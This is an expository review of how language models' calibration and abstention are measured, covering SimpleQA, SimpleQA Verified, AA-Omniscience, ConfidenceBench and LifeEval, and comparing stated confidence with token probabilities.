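The difficulty of the questions can outweigh everything else in the Brier score. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.0475, much better than the 0.20 of the perfectly recalibrated model in the example, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Brier scores are safest for comparing confidence signals on the same set of answers. For models with different accuracy, comparing the components of the score is more informative than comparing the totals.

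A penalty score at a single L combines what the model knows with how well it decides when to answer. Six right answers and four wrong ones score 2 at L = 1, and so do two right answers and eight abstentions. Moon similarly notes that models scoring below zero may lack the knowledge or may have chosen badly when to answer. Reporting the counts of right answers, errors and abstentions takes no extra work and separates the cases in this example. To tell poor knowledge from poor decisions in general, a tester also needs the answers the model would have given where it abstained.

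The risk-coverage curve shows what a model could achieve if someone chose the right confidence cut-off for it, but not whether the model would abstain below that cut-off on its own.

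## What benchmarks report about released models

Most published figures on abstention and verbalised confidence come from benchmarks, in which a tester gives many models the same questions and prompt. Some benchmarks record only whether each model answers or declines, while others also ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Benchmark builders usually pick questions that are hard for models, which affects how overconfident the models look.

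### SimpleQA

Later benchmarks borrowed much of SimpleQA's design, though the models that Wei and colleagues tested on it in 2024 are long out of date. For each question, a paid annotator wrote the question and answer and linked to a page supporting the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites.

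To estimate how many faulty questions remained in their benchmark, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of its questions. The automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong, and the researchers read all 56. The grader had made a mistake in 15 cases and the annotator in 13, which left 28 faulty questions. One asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but it had shown the car in both 2014 and 2015. The researchers estimated from this that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty. That hardly matters for a model that gets most of the questions wrong, but if a model scored 95%, more than half of its apparent errors could be due to faulty questions.

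The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The results for six of the eight models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
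| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 |

GPT-4o answered almost every question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined more than a third. Per hundred questions, GPT-4o gave about 9 more right answers and 25 more wrong ones. GPT-4o has the higher F-score (38.4 against 35.0), but that measure rewards guessing. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher, at −7 points per hundred questions against −23, though both score below the zero they would get by declining every question.

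o1-mini and GPT-4o-mini got nearly the same number of questions right, but o1-mini made far fewer errors because it declined more often. The o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) suggests that this may help them recognise when they don't know an answer. That is plausible, but the o1 models also had different training, and a table of scores can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

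Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was consistently well below it. Larger models were better calibrated, with o1-preview ahead of o1-mini and GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini.

For o1-preview, answer agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence, which was too high on the same questions. Across 100 replies to each question, the share giving the most frequent answer roughly matched that answer's accuracy. The match may be partly luck, because the researchers grouped answers by exact text. This method would count "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers, which makes agreement look lower than it is.

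### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

SimpleQA's annotators saw four replies from OpenAI models to each question as they wrote it, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the project, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, one came from GPT-3.5, to make the questions slightly easier.

A rule like this can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 100 questions. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so it is right on 70 on average. Keeping only the questions on which at least one of four replies from this model is wrong removes the 60 it always gets right, so its accuracy on the remaining questions falls below 70% while its stated confidence stays the same.

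- The 60 questions it always gets right all disappear.
- The 20 it always gets wrong all stay.
- Of the 20 it gets right half the time, about 19 stay, since the chance of four right replies in a row is 1 in 16.

That leaves about 39 questions, of which the model will get roughly 9 right. The model is unchanged and still states 70% confidence, but its accuracy has fallen to 24%.

The effect is largest when the tested model also did the filtering, and it shrinks as the two models' errors overlap less. GPT-4o was probably similar to the models used for filtering. Wei and colleagues did not measure how much of the overconfidence came from their selection rule. To do so, they would also have needed stated confidences on the rejected questions.

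The answer-agreement result for o1-preview is some evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation. Selection should also make agreement look too high, but o1-preview's agreement didn't look too high. Grouping answers by exact text could have hidden part of the effect, though.

Wei and colleagues tested Claude models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. The best Claude model got just 28.9% right, which shows that SimpleQA is hard for models in general. The concern about calibration remains, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and are likely to share many mistakes. Choosing questions that GPT-4 gets wrong may therefore also select questions that Claude gets wrong. The calibration comparisons that Wei and colleagues describe also involve only OpenAI's models.

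The finding that models are overconfident is safest when limited to hard questions. On a mixture of easy and hard questions, a model might show much less overconfidence, or none.

### SimpleQA Verified and the instruction to guess

Google made the 1,000-question SimpleQA Verified by removing near-duplicate questions, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. It also applied another partial filter for difficulty, this time against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any selection effect now extends to three companies' models.

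Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark on new models and describes its method in *SimpleQA Verified*. Since August 2026, it has accompanied every question with an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and explains that a wrong answer carries no penalty. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch reports only the share of questions answered correctly, so Haiku 4.5 could not have scored above 18%, even if it could have answered some of the declined questions correctly.

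Epoch compared nine wordings of an instruction, plus the bare question, on 12 models. Among the models it retested, the chosen instruction cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. The instruction suits a test of how much models know, but it removes abstention as a signal of uncertainty. A model that scores 60% now answers nearly all of the other 40% wrongly, and the results don't show which of those questions it would have declined without the instruction.

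The change also shows that abstention depends strongly on the prompt. A few sentences nearly eliminated it, so Haiku 4.5's 82% reflects how the model responds to a bare question rather than a fixed trait.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) instead encouraged models to decline to answer. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty using models from many companies. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour it and related models.

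The prompt tells the model to make clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. A grading model then sorts the replies into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Partially correct replies are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" for the coke question. The two main measures are

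$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score is the penalty score with L = 1. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 with 67. The improvement is larger than the difference between those scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

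Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly. It declines or partially answers the remaining 9% or so. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get fully right, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. The published accuracy and net score are rounded, so the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

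When Gemini 4 Carbon can't give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 4% of the time. This hallucination rate is the lowest on the list, tied with Gemini 4 Argon's. Fable 5.2's rate is more than 50%, but its net score is higher than Carbon's.

### Why the two measures disagree

If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the net score as a fraction is

$$\text{net} = A - H(1 - A)$$

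For Fable 5.2 this gives 0.79 − 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.67. Even a model that never gave a wrong answer would need 67% accuracy to match it. The top three entries are all Fable 5.2 at different settings, and the third has a net score of 64, so Carbon's score can't be higher than that. With H at 0.04, Carbon's accuracy is at most about 65%. Carbon gives very few wrong answers, but Fable 5.2 scores higher because its additional correct answers outnumber its wrong ones.

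A model can also have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Its net score works out at about −6, well below the 4.8 of Claude 4.1 Opus, which gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it didn't get right.

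A new version of a model can have a better net score but a worse hallucination rate than the previous one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 had a net score 7 points above that of Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. This can happen even if the model decides correctly when to answer. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that answers questions it has a 60% chance of getting right therefore improves its expected net score, but also makes more errors than if it had abstained.

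As an extreme case, suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and reports exactly that. Its best policy is to answer everything, which gives it a net score of 60. But because it never abstains, all its failures are wrong answers, and its hallucination rate is 100%. The hallucination rate therefore doesn't measure calibration. It is more useful to someone who thinks errors are much worse than abstentions, though they would also want to know how many questions the model answers.

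Each model's hallucination rate is also calculated over a different set of questions, the ones that model did not answer correctly. For Fable 5.2 that is about a fifth of the benchmark, and for Claude 4.5 Haiku it was 84% of the 2025 version. Haiku's lack of knowledge may have been easy to detect on some of those questions, which a stronger model would have answered correctly.

Developers also run the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 on the publicly released questions, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale, which is slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. The scores are similar even though Mythos 5.1 declines less often and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The card's section on factual hallucinations reports no figures for stated confidence, so it shows how often the model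 answers but not how reliable its stated confidence would be.

It isn't always clear which model produced an answer, because Anthropic's safeguards sometimes pass a question to an older model. When Fable 5 ranked first in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the safeguards had passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. The score therefore measures a product made up of two models, and a change in it could come from either model or from the safeguards.

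The rankings also don't show how the models would rank under another prompt. Artificial Analysis tells models that declining is better than answering wrongly, while Epoch tells them that there is no penalty for guessing. A model that tends to decline and one that tends to guess could rank in opposite orders under the two prompts.

### ConfidenceBench

Benchmarks that ask for a percentage can detect things that abstention counts miss. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100. The first author wrote all the questions by hand and has kept them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

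- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option
- recall of exact words, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a *Harry Potter* book
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a guesser who picks one of the four options at random, always states 25% confidence, and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse.

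This comparison disadvantages the models more than it appears to, because the guesser's low Brier score comes partly from being wrong so reliably. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time. If it had stated 67% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.220, which is also worse than the guesser. Its actual score was 0.191. A fairer test is whether each model's stated confidences score better than a constant forecast at its own accuracy, a, which would score a(1 − a). The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores.

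| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
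| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often, but Claude's confidences better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidences were no better than giving every answer the same confidence, and Flash-Lite's were much worse. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy was almost the same in both groups.

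The volunteer's confidences were the most informative, although the two best models had slightly better Brier scores. This result comes from one person with internet access and one minute per question, so it is only a rough guide to how people compare with models.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. They were underconfident about their guesses, although this category was meant to catch overconfidence.

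GPT-5 allows a rare controlled comparison because its Low, Standard and High versions are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Their Brier scores were 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121. Reasoning beyond the Low level seems to help, but the gap between Standard and High is smaller than the variation between runs.

Refusals make some of the other scores harder to interpret. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. Most refusals on the word-recall questions came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions, so its score partly reflects restrictions on reproducing such text.

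### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be more overconfident on harder questions, and they are often underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to their analyses in advance, and they list where they departed from the plan.

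Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied widely between tests, as the results for two OpenAI models show (in per cent):

| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic puzzles | 36 | 86 | 97 | 82 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85 | 93 | 86 | 83 |
| School reading comprehension | 93 | 79 | 98 | 76 |
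| Science questions | 97 | 92 | 98 | 83 |

On the same logic puzzles, GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points and o3, a reasoning model, was underconfident by 15. The puzzles were hard for GPT-4o but easy for o3. o3 was underconfident on all four tests because its average confidence stayed close to 80% while its accuracy was higher.

The logic-puzzle figures use 86 of the original 230 questions, because Michael and colleagues kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply. They also dropped 54 replies in which models hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", for which they had not planned a scoring method. Including those replies might have made the models look a little less overconfident.

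In another test, the researchers showed models ready-made answers, 52% of them correct, and told each model that the answers were its own. Average confidence in the answers was 54% for o3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 96% for its successor, Sonnet 4, so a newer model is not necessarily better calibrated.

Comparing different tests mixes difficulty with subject matter, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and the model estimates the person's age at death. The model then gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability for any estimate, so the researchers don't need individual dates of death. They also don't select questions according to whether models got them wrong, which avoids the main problem with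 SimpleQA's selection rule.

The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time on average, and nearly all the models came within four points of that. They differed much more in their confidence. When the guess had to be within one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 points between the hardest and easiest versions, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

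Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too weakly to difficulty. If a model's confidence moves only about half as far as its accuracy, it can easily end up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without a bias towards overconfidence. On this account, a benchmark of hard questions will tend to show overconfidence even in a model that is underconfident about the easy questions people ask it every day.

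Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence increased as the best achievable accuracy fell, and found that this varied a great deal between models. A slope of 0 means overconfidence doesn't depend on difficulty, and a slope of about 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated much the same confidence whether its answer had to be within one year or within 20. The average slope was 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. The reasoning models also had a lower average calibration error, at 0.037 against 0.150.

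Some of the reasoning models may have had an unfair advantage, because the life tables are public and were probably in their training data. Michael and colleagues had another model check every reply for signs that it drew on specific values from the tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. Without the suspect replies, each of these three models has at most 45 left, too few to say much. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because 692 of its 751 replies in this check showed no sign of the tables. Its calibration error on those 692 was 0.037, compared with 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3 on replies that also showed no sign of them. The tables therefore can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage, but Sonnet 3.7 is also newer than Haiku 3, so the difference between them may not be due to reasoning.

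## Verbalised confidence compared with token probabilities

A model's stated confidence can be too high and still be the best available signal of its uncertainty. The usual alternative is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Researchers have compared the two since 2022 and reached contradictory results, partly because they measure this probability in different ways.

### The first answers

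Interest in asking models for their confidence grew partly because tuning seemed to have made token probabilities less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report for the finding that a pretrained model's answer probabilities match its accuracy well and that tuning makes the match worse.

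*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tuned models could make up for this by stating their confidence. The researchers gave five chat models 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Token probabilities were unavailable for many tuned models, so the researchers measured agreement among ten sampled answers instead and called it "conditional probability". Later papers sometimes cite the result as if it were about token probabilities.

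Each cell below gives the ECE of answer agreement, then the ECE of verbalised confidence. Tian and colleagues may have squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy when calculating ECE, so these figures are best compared only with each other.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
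| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons. This rose to 14 when the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most likely one. This method reduced GPT-4's ECE on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056. Tian and colleagues got the idea from the fact that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

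The advantage of verbalised confidence over token probabilities was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where a larger area is better. On this measure, verbalised confidence with a single guess did better in only 8 of the 15 comparisons. For Llama-2, it had a lower ECE on all three datasets but a smaller area on two of them. For Claude 1, it had a smaller area on all three.

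Verbalised confidence may look better calibrated partly because the token probabilities were estimated from only ten samples. If a model gives its most common answer 85% of the time, all ten samples will agree about one time in five, giving an estimate of 100%. But doubling the number of samples didn't meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration, so the small sample is probably not the main reason. Sampling was at a further disadvantage with the Claude models, because Tian and colleagues used a default setting that discards less likely tokens, which makes answers agree more often than they would under the full probabilities.

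In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers was a better measure of uncertainty than verbalised confidence. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), the stated confidences in that study mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, which leaves few distinct values for ranking answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) did test token probabilities, and found them better than verbalised confidence on less common questions. But Kim and Kang (2026), who review both studies in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, report that Ni and colleagues' prompt asked the model only to mark its answer as certain or uncertain, which is a much coarser signal than a percentage.

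### What tuning does to token probabilities

A tuned chat model normally receives text in a chat format, with markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of this format from the effect of tuning. They used pretrained and tuned versions of six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, and read the probabilities of the four options on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

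The pretrained versions had an average ECE of 0.06. The tuned versions were more accurate, but their average ECE was 0.19 without the chat format and 0.22 with it, so tuning caused most of the increase. The size of the increase varied widely between models. Between the pretrained version and the tuned version in chat format, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

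Token probabilities can be overconfident and still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. But AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, rose with accuracy. Falcon 7B got 29% of the questions right and had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while GPT-4 Turbo got 87% right and had an AUROC of 0.86. Plaut and colleagues then used 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability cut-off below which a model should abstain. This substantially improved scores when a wrong answer lost one or two points.

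Tuning therefore seems to distort the scale of token probabilities more than it destroys the information in them. If verbalised confidence has a lower ECE than token probabilities but ranks answers no better, recalibrating the token probabilities may remove its advantage.

### The same answer after different text

Earlier comparisons often changed several things at once. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, for example, the sampled answer could differ from the answer the model gave when asked for its confidence, so the two measures could apply to different answers. Kim and Kang instead keep the answer fixed.

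They tested five open chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets, giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 answers each. Two of the datasets were multiple-choice exams, but in the main experiment they left out the options and asked for free text. The prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and tells the model to put its answer after the word "Guess:". Each reply contained both the answer and the verbalised confidence. They labelled each answer right or wrong by matching it against the reference.

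Kim and Kang then kept all three the same and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the answer's token probability. A language model can compute the probability of any words after any text, whether or not it would have written them. To adjust for length, Kim and Kang took the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

In the bare context, the answer directly followed the question. In the original context, it followed the full confidence prompt and the word "Guess:", where the model had written it. The figures below are averages over the 20 settings.

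| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence (fixed) | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability, original context | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Verbalised confidence has a clearly higher AUROC than token probability in the bare context, but a lower one in the original context. Token probability ranked answers better in the original context in all 20 settings, a change that relabelling the scores could not produce.

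The two average ECEs look identical, but this is because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. In a single setting, the gap between the signals is

$$g = \text{ECE}_{\text{verbalised}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{token}}$$

The gap averaged 0.304 in absolute value in the bare context, and switching to the original context changed the gap by 0.287 on average. The choice of context therefore mattered almost as much as the difference being measured. Switching contexts changed which signal was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings. It also changed which signal was better at ranking in 8 settings, counting only changes where the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts.

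Which context gives the lower ECE depends on how accurate the model is. The average token probability was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one. If a model with those averages got 30% of its answers right, its average probability would differ from its accuracy by 0.15 in the bare context and 0.43 in the original one, so the bare context would look better. If it got 70% right, the differences would be 0.55 and 0.03, and the original context would look better. In Kim and Kang's data, the original context gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%.

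### Why the instruction matters so much

The request for a probability is the most obvious possible cause, since it might make the model answer more carefully. Kim and Kang tested this by adding to the prompt in steps, with the answer always following "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| A request for a short guess and nothing else | 0.582 | 0.719 |
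| The confidence prompt without its request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| The full confidence prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Asking for a probability raised the token probabilities but left the ranking almost unchanged. The biggest improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. The order of the steps affects how much each one seems to contribute, so Kim and Kang don't assign fixed shares to them.

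A likely explanation is that different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. After a bare question about the Rosenblatt Award, a chat model might begin "The award went to" or "In 2010", which leaves little probability for a reply that starts with "Michio Sugeno". The size of this reduction will vary between questions for reasons unrelated to whether Sugeno is correct. Instructing the model to write only the name removes most of this effect, so the name's probability better reflects the choice between names.

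This would also explain why the problem mostly disappears in multiple-choice tests. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, the ECE gap moved by less than 0.06 for four of the five models, and the signal that ranked better never changed. For the fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap moved by 0.15 and 0.34 on the two datasets. Multiple-choice comparisons are therefore less sensitive to the surrounding text, but they also avoid the wording problem of free-text answers.

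The original context also favours the answer written there, because the researchers always had the model pick the most probable next token. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with a prompt asking for a short guess. When a model's two answers to a question differed, the answer from the confidence prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other in its own context and 0.121 lower after the short-guess prompt.

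### Which earlier results survive

Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 published studies that compared a verbalised signal with a probability or an agreement rate. Nine methods measured the probability or agreement rate under a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six used a prompt that did. For four of the 15, the studies did not fully state this choice. The published conclusions may well be right for the prompts used, but the claim that "token probability is better calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the text that came before the answer.

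Tian and colleagues' result is hard to overturn by questioning where the token probability was read, because they sampled answers and had no token probabilities to read. Their result is also hard to extend to small open models. In those Kim and Kang tested, the token probability had a lower average ECE than verbalised confidence in every context, even though they used Tian and colleagues' prompt to elicit the verbalised confidence. This may be because GPT-4 was better at stating its confidence than a model with 8 billion parameters.

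A system that checks its own answer before showing it should use the probability under the prompt that produced the answer, where the token probability performed better on average on both measures. If the answers come from elsewhere, the system can't assume the same cut-off will work. Kim and Kang used isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores without reversing their order, to learn a correction from marked answers in one context. Applying that correction in the other context made the Brier score worse by 0.12 to 0.15.

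The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters, so size doesn't appear to remove the problem. It was smaller in pretrained models, where its direction varied. Other choices had less consistent effects. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by 0.005 in the original one, and changing how ECE was estimated moved it by at most 0.027.

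### Whose answer is it?

One problem with verbalised confidence is that it depends on where the answer appears to come from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, with the answer placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

On multiple-choice MMLU, the six open models were on average 18 percentage points more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The difference was 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high", and 16 points for P(True). When the models stated percentages, it ranged from under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. On an open-ended version of MMLU, the difference was 17 points for stated percentages. For GPT-5.2, it was 11 points on the multiple-choice version.

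Chat models' frequent deference to users can't explain the result, because it would push confidence the other way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models report higher confidence in an answer because they appear to have generated it. The wording may also contribute. The prompt for percentages uses "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so the conditions differ in more than the position of the text.

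One paper proposes presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model to rate its confidence. This lowered ECE, as expected when overconfident models become less confident. The paper doesn't report AUROC, and the confidence ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily with and without this framing, so the method may do little to identify errors.

In the same study, the tuned models' average ECE in the chat format was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for token probabilities. This doesn't settle the main comparison, because the models rated each of the four options separately, including ones they would never have chosen. The token probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 100%, but the stated confidences could. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the stated confidences added up to between about 200% and 315% on average, depending on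 the method. These totals show that the ratings are inconsistent, but not how well a model rates the one answer it would give.

Kim and Kang found a smaller preference for a model's own answers when the prompt didn't say whose answer it was. They placed various answers after "Guess:" and had the model fill in the probability. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct answer. Across all questions, models gave correct answers only 6 points more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and gave both the same confidence in 46% of pairs.

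The spelling of the answer had a larger effect. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and switching from the first listed alias to the standard form raised confidence by 11 points. With the alias, the correct answer got slightly less confidence than the wrong one. These models' stated confidence partly reflects how familiar an answer looks.

### A test outside English

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared verbalised confidence with token probability in seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered questions in 16 African languages and English from AfriMMLU, a professional translation of 500 multiple-choice MMLU questions. In the African languages, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English, the two errors were about equal.

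Grimbly used separate prompts for the two signals, and they led to the same option on only 73% of the African-language questions. This mismatch can't fully explain the extra error, which remained on questions where both prompts led to the same option. The extra error also appeared in six of the seven models. The difference was small on a second translated test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

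Both signals also ranked answers less well in the African languages than in English. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for token probability and from 0.71 to 0.54 for verbalised confidence. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages, and hard questions lower AUROC in English as well, so part of the fall may come from difficulty rather than language.

Recalibration can lower ECE without making a confidence score more useful for deciding which questions to answer. Fitting a correction for each language cut the token probability's ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but couldn't change the ranking of answers by confidence. A model held to its English error rate could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, and the correction left that share essentially unchanged.

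### Where stated confidence comes from

A model's stated confidence could be its token probabilities converted into a percentage. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Activations at the line break after the answer, the position identified in the earlier swapping experiment, accounted for 38%.

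They also altered the activations just before the answer, which directly produce its first token. Stated confidence didn't change, although the same alterations at the line break changed it substantially. The model's rating therefore seems to come from an assessment of the completed answer, separate from the process that generated the words.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the internal assessment behind stated confidence as richer than token probability, and it does contain other information, but stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the same experiment. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

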